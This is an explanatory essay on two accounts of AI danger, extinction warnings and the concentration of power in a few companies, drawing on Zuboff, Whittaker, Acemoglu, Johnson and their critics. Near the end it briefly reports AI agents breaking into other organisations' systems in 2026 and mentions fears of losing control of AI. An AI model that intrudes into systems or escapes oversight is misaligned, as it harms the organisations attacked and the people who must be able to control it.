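# Concentrated power or extinction: what Zuboff, Whittaker, Acemoglu and Johnson see as the danger of AI

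## Two accounts of what makes AI dangerous

People who think artificial intelligence is dangerous disagree about what the danger is. Some worry that AI systems may become more capable than the people who build them. If these systems also behave in ways their developers or users did not intend, which researchers call misalignment, they could do damage that nobody can stop, up to the death of everyone. Others worry about a concentration of power, in which control over economic, political or informational decisions passes to a few companies, states or people. They argue that a few companies, together with the states that work with them, hold the data, the computers and the models, and can use that position to decide matters in which workers, voters and courts used to have a say.

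An extinction warning is a public claim that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all people. Some of the best-known warnings come from people who run frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Scholars of corporate power find this suspicious because these people also sell the technology they warn about.

### The scholars

Shoshana Zuboff is a professor emerita at Harvard Business School and, according to Hachette Book Group's *Shoshana Zuboff*, co-directs a research fellowship on surveillance capitalism at the Harvard Kennedy School. "Surveillance capitalism" is her name for an economy that takes data about people's lives and sells predictions of their behaviour and influence over it. Her main work, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), sets out the idea at length.

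Meredith Whittaker has been president of the Signal Foundation, which oversees the encrypted messaging app Signal, since 2022. According to Time magazine, she previously spent 13 years at Google, where she helped lead staff protests against the company's AI work for the US military, and then advised the chair of the Federal Trade Commission on the link between corporate concentration and harm from AI. Her essay *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) is about the influence that technology companies' money and computers give them over academic AI research.

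Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Johnson is a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. In their book *Power and Progress* (2023), they review a thousand years of technical change and argue that new machines make most people better off only where there is countervailing power, meaning that workers, voters, courts or rival organisations can check those who control a technology. In 2024 they shared the Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson for work on how institutions form and affect prosperity.

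Other critics often come up alongside these four. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, founded and directs the Distributed AI Research Institute. Google fired her in 2020 over a paper on the costs and biases of large language models, as Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) recounts. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote the paper with Gebru and others. It popularized the phrase "stochastic parrots" for such models. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, directs research at Gebru's institute and wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with Bender. The AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded in 2017, publishes research on the AI industry's market and political power.

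### What the word "existential" covers

The two accounts cannot be set against each other as "power or extinction", because the standard definition of existential risk covers more than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly each of them fares). He kept the word "existential" for risks that are global in scope and terminal in intensity, where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", which could happen without anyone dying.

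Bostrom's own list includes tyranny twice. In the first scenario, a fundamentalist movement comes to dominate the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to make revolt impossible, which could hold humanity back permanently. In the second, a small group sets up a "repressive totalitarian global regime" because it controls the first superintelligent machine and chooses its goals. The future might then reflect only the "idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers" of that machine. A critic of Silicon Valley could have written that line, though it comes from the founding paper of a field that many such critics reject. Bostrom thought the first scenario much less likely than sudden extinction, but he gave "substantial probability" to the group of scenarios that includes the second.

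Later writers continued to count tyranny as an existential risk. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) classed existential catastrophes by their lasting outcome: a world without humans, a world whose civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Existential risk* gives human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as examples.

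The key word is "permanent". Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible, but he classed it as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. Lock-in, by contrast, is a state of affairs that the people inside it can no longer change, even over very long periods. Stable totalitarianism is total rule by a state or small group that has removed every usual cause of its fall.

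An existential risk, in the usual technical sense, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The danger that a few companies or governments will rule forever is therefore an existential risk. Fifty bad years of corporate rule followed by reform would not meet that definition, though they could still be very grave. Whether AI companies' power could become permanent is a separate question, and people disagree about it.

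The concept of existential catastrophe is also less precise than it looks. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to" and surveys rival definitions. Some count lost potential, while others count lost expected value, which is the average worth of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. The choice of definition affects whether a tyranny qualifies. Suppose a brutal world government takes power with a 90% chance of lasting forever, but by luck it falls. No existential catastrophe took place if the test is lost potential, because humanity's potential survived. Under the expected-value definition, the catastrophe happened when the government seized power, because most of what anyone could reasonably hope for was lost that day.

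### May 2023

The two accounts came into direct conflict in the spring of 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of three frontier labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, but Meta's leaders did not.

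The sentence leaves out how AI would cause extinction, how likely this is and what anyone should do about it. It was deliberately brief because, according to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. The organisers wanted the risk of extinction addressed alongside present harms. In the press release, their director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as risks that people are already grappling with, and asked governments and industry to confront the threat to human existence too.

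About four weeks earlier, at the beginning of May, Hinton had resigned from Google and warned in interviews that AI could soon surpass human intelligence and learn how to destroy humanity on its own. Whittaker responded the same week in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*.

In her answer, Whittaker said she had not seen Hinton at the rallies when she was organising inside Google, and that he had not publicly supported the critics the company pushed out. He had since said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own, which Whittaker called stunning. The harms AI already does fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in precarious jobs, and she argued that for them those harms are existential. To her, Hinton's remark sounded like a rich man saying that such harms did not threaten his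 own existence.

When an interviewer asked Whittaker whether people should worry that AI will wipe out humanity, she replied that she saw no evidence that large machine-learning models have "the spark of consciousness", and that "we can still unplug the servers". Hinton's warning, however, concerned what the machines might be able to do, not whether they are conscious. She agreed with the interviewer that such talk distracts people from "what's real on the ground" with "a thing that is largely kind of made up". Above all, in her view, it distracts them from the fact that a handful of corporations decide what the technology does and whom it serves. Her remedy was for workers to organise and collectively refuse to do the work.

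Some of this disagreement is about the word "existential". Bostrom calls a risk existential only if it is terminal for all of humankind. He classes a lifetime prison sentence as terminal but personal, and the genocide of a people as terminal but local. The harms Whittaker listed do not meet his standard, however severe they are. The deeper disagreement is about the standpoint from which to judge harm. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that even the world wars and the great epidemics, though tragic for the people they struck, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole. Whittaker does not accept that standpoint as neutral, and she asks who is in a position to adopt it.

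### Three meanings of "dismissing extinction"

Whittaker's reply dismisses the extinction warning in several ways, and one can be right even if the others are wrong. A critic who dismisses such a warning may mean that it is false, or at least that no good evidence supports it. The critic may mean that it is less urgent than harms already under way, or that it serves the companies whether or not it is true.

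These judgments are independent of one another. A firm that makes fire doors profits from warnings about fire, but those warnings can still be true. A warning can also be sincere, bring its author no benefit, and be wrong. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, David Karpf (2026), a scholar of technology and politics, doubts the insiders' claim without accusing them of bad faith. Writing in September 2026 after another insider had raised the alarm, he grants that the insiders mean it and that "this isn't just marketing hype", but adds that their belief is no reason for anybody else to share it.

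Whittaker went furthest in disputing that the extinction risk is real. At a conference in Berlin in June 2023, a few days after the one-sentence statement, she denied that there was any evidence that AI "is on the brink of malevolent superintelligence or ever will be", as Meyer (2023) reported in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*. The words "or ever will be" make her claim much stronger, because they add a forecast that no evidence will ever turn up. Gebru's position is milder. According to the summary in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she expressed scepticism about claims of existential risk in October 2026 and called them overblown.

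The judgment about urgency has the most supporters. Whittaker made it in May 2023 when she spoke of distraction. Bender and Hanna made it that August in a *Scientific American* essay, under a headline about focusing on the real harm AI causes "over the end-of-humanity hype". Acemoglu reached a similar view in a different way. In his August 2024 Project Syndicate column, *The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong*, he argued that the debate focuses far too much on catastrophe from superintelligent machines and too little on what people will do with the technology. Johnson did not co-write that column. He did co-write *Power and Progress*, which ties him to its argument about who steers technology, but reading Acemoglu's later view of the safety debate into that book would be a stretch.

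Gebru charges that the warnings serve the companies. In the October 2026 interview, she said that the leaders of the AI firms market their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. "What is actually happening is regulatory capture", she said. Regulatory capture occurs when officials write or enforce rules to suit the companies those rules should restrain. Whittaker's view is similar. In 2023, Meyer understood Whittaker to suspect an attempt to divert the world's attention from bias, disinformation and mass surveillance.

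The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted companies to build AI as fast as they could, shared the critics' suspicion about whom the warnings might help, though he and Whittaker agreed on almost nothing else. In the same week of June 2023, he too called the position of those who warn of existential risk unscientific, and said that the regulation they sought could create a cartel of government-approved vendors.

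Therefore, no single piece of evidence can settle whether "dismissing extinction" is reasonable. The behaviour of AI systems is evidence of whether the warnings are true, and the record of lobbying helps show whom the warnings benefit.

### What Zuboff has and has not said

Zuboff is harder to classify, and other writers have done so too quickly. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a paper that treats the threat of superintelligence as speculation, says that she and Whittaker both stressed throughout 2025 that the story of an imminent machine takeover serves an ideological purpose. This fits Whittaker's record, but Zuboff's best-known statements are about something else.

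In *The Definite Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff (2020) defines surveillance capitalism partly as a threat to "human nature" in this century as significant as industrial capitalism was to the natural world in the previous two. She fears there for people's capacity to direct their own lives, not for the survival of the species. The phrase "existential risk" appears in the magazine's introduction to a March 2021 interview, Hayward's *Shoshana Zuboff on why Big Tech is the biggest threat to democracy* (2021), but Zuboff herself talks about democracy, which she compares to a child's hoop that falls over as soon as the runner stops paying attention. She traces her worry to a childhood in the shadow of totalitarianism and the murder of her family in Europe. She has "nothing but hope" that the new Biden administration will bring the companies under democratic control, which suggests that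 she thinks the danger can be reversed.

By July 2026 her tone was much darker. *They steal our data, they steal our democracy* (Zuboff, 2026), an essay for the newspaper *El País*, has "totalitarians-for-profit" in its title. The summary above the text blames a group of corporate power brokers for a worldwide "democratic collapse". It calls for abolishing business practices that it considers to do unacceptable moral and human harm, and cites the abolition of child labour and slavery as precedent. The catastrophe and the remedy are both political, and any existential threat Zuboff describes is to democracy. None of this is a claim that warnings of human extinction are false, less urgent, or useful to the companies.

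## How data, computing power and automation are said to concentrate control

All four scholars explain how a small group comes to make decisions for a large one. Zuboff begins with the data people leave behind online, Whittaker with the computers that process it, and Acemoglu and Johnson with the machines employers buy to replace or watch their workers.

### From behavioural data to public authority

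Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, divides the growth of surveillance capitalism into four stages, each dependent on the one before. At each stage, companies find a new way to make money that harms society in a new way and gives them a power she thinks belongs to democratic government.

In 2000, during the dot-com crash, Google's investors were threatening to leave and the company did not yet know how to make money from its search engine. Its data scientists found that searching and browsing produced more behavioural data than Google needed to improve the service, and that this data could predict whether a person would click on an advertisement. Google's revenue grew by 3,590% between 2001 and 2004. Most users did not know they were supplying the data, and no law stopped the company from treating it as its own property. The buyers are advertisers, political campaigns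 and anyone else who wants to know what people will do next. Zuboff cites a 2022 finding by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that advertising auctions exposed the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day, compared with 376 times for the average European, who is protected by stricter privacy laws.

Data on this scale are of little use without powerful computers and analysts, so in the second stage the companies acquire both. They then decide which questions to study and keep most of the answers to themselves. Zuboff calls the result "epistemic inequality", the gap between "what I can know and what can be known about me".

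In the third stage, the companies use this knowledge to change what people do, by choosing what each person sees and adjusting it according to how they respond. Zuboff's main example is Facebook, which redesigned its News Feed in 2018 to favour posts that drew comments and emotional reactions. Staff wrote in an internal presentation that year that "our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". Political parties in Poland and elsewhere in Europe complained that the redesign forced them to publish far more negative material to reach voters. Facebook's own researchers proposed ways to slow the spread of such posts, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected changes that would have reduced engagement.

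In the fourth stage, the companies compete with governments. In April 2020 a coalition of 130 scientists from eight European countries was designing a smartphone system to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19 and to give health authorities data for research. Apple and Google then introduced their own, incompatible protocol. European officials asked Apple to let their apps run properly on the iPhone, and Apple refused. A data scientist at one of the two companies told Zuboff that "the owner of the OS is the Emperor", meaning the phone's operating system.

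Zuboff presents this example as more one-sided than it is. Many privacy researchers preferred the companies' design because it kept records on people's phones instead of on a central server. Even so, elected governments wanted a different design, and two companies could refuse them.

Zuboff treats AI as a product of these stages. In 2022 she argued that the companies' dominance of AI depended wholly on the data they had secretly extracted, and in *El País* in December 2025 she described AI as a continuation of surveillance capitalism. In July 2026 she blamed the companies' algorithms for trapping citizens in information overload and misinformation while political leaders improvise from one crisis to the next. If AI depends on secret extraction, outlawing extraction would also remove much of the companies' power over AI. That dependence looks less certain than it did in 2022, because language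 models learn largely from books, code and public web pages, and OpenAI and Anthropic built leading models without first owning a search engine or a social network.

### How far companies can steer people

The third stage is the hardest to prove. In *Book Review*, an assessment of Zuboff's 2019 book, Hafermalz (2021) accepted that personal data make advertising more persuasive but found the idea of behaviour modification "vague and difficult to verify". To show that a company has modified someone's behaviour, one has to know what the person would have done otherwise. Hafermalz, who studies organisations, asked whether she had really chosen to review the book or whether Twitter, Google and Amazon had engineered her choice. She wanted to know what the technology did and how often it failed, but found metaphors instead. Some of Zuboff's claims also came from the publicity of vendors, who have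 an incentive to exaggerate how well their products persuade people, and a critic who repeats such claims may end up promoting those products.

A case in the 2022 paper comes closest to a reply. Donald Trump's 2016 campaign held data on almost 200 million American voters. With Facebook staff working inside its team, it picked out people it wanted to discourage from voting, including 3.5 million Black citizens. Black turnout fell from 66.6% in 2012 to 59.6% in 2016, and Zuboff concludes that surveillance capitalism "tipped the scales for Trump".

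Zuboff's own figures do not support so strong a conclusion. One analysis she cites found that Black turnout fell by 5.3 percentage points in the swing states, where the campaign was said to have concentrated its targeting, and by 4.3 points elsewhere. The advertisements might therefore explain about one point of the swing-state decline. An obvious explanation for the rest is that Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot. In one Milwaukee precinct, only 206 of the 636 people the campaign marked for "deterrence" voted, but the campaign may have picked people who were already likely to stay at home. Zuboff also relies on boasts by Trump's digital director and a Facebook executive, which is the kind of evidence Hafermalz warned about.

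A small effect can still matter in a close election. Trump won Michigan in 2016 by fewer than 11,000 votes. In an experiment published in 2012, Facebook showed a message about voting to some 61 million users, and the researchers credited it with about 340,000 extra votes, or roughly one for every 180 people. The message did not give Facebook control over how people behaved, but few other organisations could produce that many votes by changing a web page.

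The objection weakens the rest of Zuboff's account much less. Apple and Google overruled European health ministries without having to change anyone's mind, because they controlled the phones.

### Who owns the computers

Whittaker's account depends on ownership of this kind. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* she argued that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from concentrated data and computing power rather than new scientific ideas. The basic methods behind neural networks were decades old, but around 2012 researchers showed that they worked far better with more data and faster chips. The companies that had grown rich on advertising already had records of billions of people's behaviour, the data centres to process them and the income to keep building more.

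Other organisations then came to depend on these companies. A start-up that cannot afford a data centre rents computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and it may take investment from the same company. A university researcher who wants to study the largest models must use a company's machines or work for the company. Zuboff gathered figures consistent with this dependence. By 2016, 57% of Americans with new doctorates in computer science were going into industry, while 11% became tenure-track academics. Private investment in AI more than doubled in 2021 to $93.5 billion, yet only 746 AI companies received funding for the first time, down from 1,051 in 2019.

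All these figures predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 with the help of Microsoft's money and computers. The rise of OpenAI and Anthropic shows that newcomers can take the lead in building models, but it does not refute Whittaker, because both companies grew by taking the older companies' investment and using their data centres. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission issued orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI as part of an inquiry into whether such partnerships distort innovation and undermine fair competition (Shahghasemi, 2026).

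Whittaker does not think that "open" models, which anyone can download and run, end this dependence. People can adapt a downloaded model and, to some extent, inspect it, but they still need chips to run it for many users, and few could afford to train its successor. They may avoid a licence fee but still pay one of the same companies for computing.

Whittaker also stresses that many of the people AI affects never chose to use it. Employers, police forces and armies buy it and apply it to others. Amazon's Flex programme, which pays drivers to deliver parcels in their own cars, is one example. In *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon* (2024), the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes a Bloomberg investigation of the algorithms that track whether drivers arrive on time and finish their routes, and then determine who gets more work and who loses it. Former managers said Amazon knew the system would make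 mistakes but thought it cheaper to trust the algorithms than to pay people to investigate wrongful dismissals.

Zuboff's evidence is clearer for police and military use. Amazon has admitted giving data from its Ring doorbells to police without a warrant or the owner's consent. In 2018 the US Congress set up a commission to advise on military AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, became its chair, and 11 of the 13 members who served under him and his deputy were technology executives. The commission admitted in its interim report that the government depended on the commercial sector, and that the AI industry was "far from depending on government business".

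In 2025 and 2026 Whittaker extended the argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks for a person instead of only answering questions. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2025 she imagined asking an agent to find a concert, book the tickets and tell friends about it. The agent would need the browser, a payment card, the calendar and the messaging app, which together would give it almost unrestricted access to the device. Much of this information would also leave the phone, because a powerful model would probably run on a company's servers. Users would tell the agent their plans, which the companies Zuboff described had to infer from scattered traces.

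Encryption does not solve this problem. Signal scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it, but the recipient's agent can read it once the phone has unscrambled it. A person who has never used an agent can therefore lose privacy because a friend uses one. How much access agents need depends partly on design. A developer could run a smaller model on the phone itself, or make the agent ask before opening each app, though an agent that keeps asking for permission saves its user very little time.

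### Why higher productivity need not raise wages

Acemoglu and Johnson are more concerned with work than with data. *Power and Progress* argues that the "productivity bandwagon" often fails. This is the book's name for the common assumption that when machines let a company produce more per worker, the company will want more workers and have to pay them better. Employers decide whether to hire by how much one more worker would add, which can be very different from average output per worker. In a factory that runs almost without people, output per worker is enormous, but another worker would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to raise pay.

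In this theory, automation affects the demand for labour in three ways. It displaces people from tasks they used to do. If the machine is cheaper than the workers it replaces, it also lowers prices or raises profits, and people spend part of the savings on things that other workers make. New technology can also create tasks for people, as Acemoglu and Johnson say electricity did by giving rise to new industries. Workers gain only when the demand created by the savings and new tasks outweighs the displacement.

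Suppose a product takes ten tasks to make, a worker does each task for 100, and customers spend 1,000 on the product in total. A machine then takes over one task for 97, so the product costs 997 to make. If its price falls to match and customers still spend 1,000, they get only 0.3% more of it, and the workers who do the other nine tasks earn about 903 between them. The product is slightly cheaper, but the workers' combined pay buys about 9% less of it than before.

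If the machine costs 30, the product costs 930. Customers get 7.5% more for their 1,000, and the extra production brings the workers' combined pay up to about 968. Because the price has also fallen, that pay buys about 4% more of the product than before. The worker whose task disappeared has lost 100 in both cases, but only the cheap machine produces savings large enough to help workers as a group. (The example leaves out the wages of the people who build the machines.)

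Acemoglu and Johnson call the first kind of machine "so-so automation". An employer will still install it for even a small saving, because the employer does not bear the worker's loss. Digital monitoring can be worse for workers. In a passage that Farrell quotes, Acemoglu and Johnson write that it may raise productivity a little, but "its main function is to extract more effort from workers".

It therefore matters who decides which machines to develop. Acemoglu and Johnson think the decision follows the vision of a small elite, at present the founders and investors of the technology industry, who have persuaded everyone else that innovation should go ahead and that society can deal with the consequences later. People listen to them because they are rich and prestigious, and the technologies they favour add to their wealth and prestige, which makes them more influential still. Control passes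 to the people who choose the technology from the workers affected by it.

### Smith's objections and Farrell's answer

Noah Smith, an economics writer and friend of Johnson's, disputes the book's argument in *Book review*, published in his newsletter Noahpinion. His strongest objection is that Acemoglu and Johnson never show that anyone can choose between technologies that replace workers and technologies that help them. They write of a "menu" of technologies, but Smith could not find a case in the book where a union or government pushed a company to develop a different one for its workers' sake. He also doubts that anyone can tell in advance how an invention will affect jobs. Leading experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists boomed. Smith would rather let companies innovate and raise workers' share afterwards, for example with wage subsidies.

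Smith also reads the history differently. Wages stagnated in early industrial Britain and grew slowly in the United States after the 1970s, but productivity grew slowly in both periods too, so there may have been few gains for workers to share. He cites estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that between 1770 and 1820 British output per worker rose by about 16% and real wages by about 12%, a much smaller gap than other historians have claimed. In China, wages soared while garment workers were using later versions of the machines that supposedly impoverished British weavers. Smith suspects Acemoglu and Johnson of circular reasoning, in which they infer from rising wages that the technology of the day created tasks and from stagnant wages that it destroyed them.

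The evidence on industrial robots is less favourable to Smith than he suggests. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo found that robots reduced employment and wages in American local labour markets. Smith answers with studies from Canada, Spain and Japan in which companies that adopted robots later employed more people. But a company with robots can grow by taking customers from rivals without them, and those rivals may then lay people off. Smith concedes elsewhere in the review that nobody knows how automation affects wages overall.

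Acemoglu and Johnson write that when two hungry people want the same loaf, "power determines who will get it". Smith's objection to this view of power is the one that drew a reply. He calls the claim empty, since whoever gets the bread must have had the power. He also could not see why "accidental success in a nonviolent marketplace of ideas" belongs in the same category as slavery and feudalism.

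Farrell defended the account of power but left aside the history and the economics of automation, except to concede a point about Henry Ford's hostility to unions. He argued that persuasion is not an accident when some people are consistently more likely to get a hearing than others. Their advantage comes from money, contacts and official position, which can be measured before an argument begins, and this answers the charge of circularity. He cited research by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu on American judges who attended economics seminars that were held in pleasant resorts and paid for by right-wing foundations. The judges' decisions changed measurably afterwards, and so did those of colleagues who worked with them.

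This is good evidence that money can buy influence over ideas, but it does not show that technologists' ideas, rather than ordinary cost-cutting, determine which machines companies build.

Farrell has a better answer to Smith's plan of sharing out the gains later. If a technology makes its owners richer and more influential, they will be better able to resist sharing the gains, and by then workers may have lost the bargaining power to insist. But this answer works only if voters can tell in advance which technology will create more jobs, and Smith could not find a set of options whose effects were known. The effects of monitoring are much easier to predict. When an employer buys software to track drivers minute by minute, both the employer and the drivers know what it is for.

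## The arguments against extinction warnings, and how well they hold

### Distraction from present harms

In 2021 Acemoglu advised readers of the *Washington Post* to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence" and fear AI for "what it is now" instead. He pointed to lost jobs, damage to democratic debate and the surveillance of Uyghurs in China.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that a present danger does not rule out a later one. Climate change already contributes to hurricanes and wildfires, but nobody concludes that it cannot cause famine by 2100. Alexander complained that Acemoglu's article contained no other argument against fearing superintelligence. This is slightly unfair, because Acemoglu had also written that AI was not capable of "anything close to true reasoning", but Alexander's main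 point holds. Alexander also checked a study that Acemoglu had co-written and cited as evidence about jobs. It found that workplaces exposed to AI were hiring fewer people for non-AI positions, but it found no visible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries, so some of the harm presented as current was still a forecast.

The distraction argument also assumes that attention and money are limited, and that talk of extinction takes some of both away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this assumption in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines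 that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

A survey cannot show what happens to budgets or laws. Participants can call every risk very worrying, but a foundation can spend a grant only once, and a parliamentary committee has time for a limited number of hearings.

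The evidence about laws is thin on both sides. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, claims that the new enthusiasm for AI safety had already influenced the European Union's AI Act. In the draft of April 2021, "safety" mostly meant the safety of people and appeared alongside their health and fundamental rights. In December 2023 the European Parliament announced, in a press release, a deal to ensure that AI itself "is safe". But this compares a draft law with a press release, and in the same sentence the Parliament also promised respect for fundamental rights and democracy.

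Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for signs of distraction in investment, lobbying, corporate messaging and legislation, and judged the distraction argument "largely unsupported". Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold in a year, but they thought ChatGPT explained this better than the warnings did. California's governor Gavin Newsom signed laws on deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. The paper also relies on examples, which show that politicians kept dealing with present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data, for instance, may do little to prevent extinction.

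A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Whittaker, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued that experts had concentrated on whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and neglected how armed forces already use it for surveillance and selecting targets. Their claim concerns a small group of officials and researchers whose time is limited, so a survey of the public cannot refute it.

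The two concerns can also go together. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has attacked corporate power throughout his career, hosted a panel in 2026 on "The Existential Threat of AI". Bender and Hanna (2026), both critics of AI hype, devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to criticising the panel.

### Whom the warnings serve

Gebru made her charge of regulatory capture on 1 October 2026, two days after President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed voluntary safety standards. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) names Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei among the executives at the White House. Voluntary standards suit companies that want to police themselves, so the agreement supports Gebru's description of what the industry is asking for.

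David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, uses the same term, but he fears that AI companies will shape the law, whereas Gebru fears that they will escape it. The journalist Amrith Ramkumar said on the public television station TPT that Sacks thinks companies like Anthropic make gloomy claims to hype their models and raise money.

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever tech executives believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid the harms already known. She also finds the timing suspicious, because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as Americans across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. But AI agents had also been breaking into other organisations' systems that summer, which would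 explain the timing at least as well. Lennard also mentions that AI stocks fell during this round of warnings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings are advertising.

Swoboda and colleagues add that industries with dangerous products, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the danger. They also cite a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive agreements to keep employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that profits from sounding dangerous would have little reason to suppress such warnings.

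Warnings from staff are harder to explain by profit. Democracy Now! reports that more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees at AI companies asked the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced systems. Ramkumar pointed out that one person giving the warnings had left Anthropic and had no obvious gain from regulation. In Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026), Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and does not run a frontier lab, grants that there is "a bunch of reason to be cynical about" the chief executives but says even they really do fear losing control of the technology.

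These warnings are good evidence that the people giving them are sincere, but weaker evidence that AI is dangerous. Ramkumar describes a community focused on AI risk, many of whose members happen to work at Anthropic. If people join a company because they already fear AI, their fear after joining is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. What they have seen inside the company could still be strong evidence, but only if outsiders can check it.

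Amodei has proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training. This does not fit Gebru's account, because a company that wanted only to regulate itself would not ask for such a law. Sacks's objection is harder to dismiss, since an established company can often afford to comply with rules that would ruin a smaller rival. Whether that happens depends on details such as which models the rules cover and who advises the regulator. Amodei also signed the voluntary standards in September, so a better test of his proposal will be whether Anthropic still supports it when a legislature tries to make it binding.

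Another objection, from Signal founder Moxie Marlinspike, is that safety monitoring itself builds surveillance. To notice that a customer is planning an attack, or that an agent is misbehaving, a company has to inspect what people ask for and what agents do for them. Even a sincere company would have to do this, so evidence of good faith doesn't answer the objection. The extent of the surveillance depends on whose activity the company records. It can record everything its own agents do in a laboratory test without collecting any customer's messages, but once people use those agents for email and banking, records of what the agents do also describe those people's private lives.

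### Whether the danger is plausible

Acemoglu's best-known reason for calm is a productivity forecast that he circulated in 2024 and published in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). He uses a version of Hulten's theorem to estimate the gain to the whole economy, multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks.

He began with an estimate that AI could do, or help with, about 20% of the work in the US economy. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI saved about 27% of labour costs. Because labour makes up only a little over half of the cost of these tasks, the total saving came to 14.4%. The forecast is therefore

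0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or a 0.66% rise in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that go into it. The gain is for the whole decade, not for each year.

The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's forecast leaves out the most important ways AI could raise productivity, especially research. If AI lets more fields make discoveries with computing power, it could double the rate of productivity growth. Many extinction warnings also begin with AI speeding up research, including research on AI itself, so the forecast leaves out the process those warnings are about.

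The result also depends on the inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applied the same framework to newer studies and a wider range of occupations. It projected a gain of about 1.5% by 2035, more than double Acemoglu's figure but still small.

Acemoglu's view has hardly changed. In June 2026 he expected AI to raise productivity by about 0.55% over ten years and thought companies could profitably automate about 5% of tasks (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He thought very large gains would need something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and he doubted that it was near. In a July essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese, he again estimated that AI could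 fully replace less than 5% of work within ten years. He recalled that a speech-recognition program reached 95% accuracy in 1997, yet consumers gained almost nothing from it for two decades.

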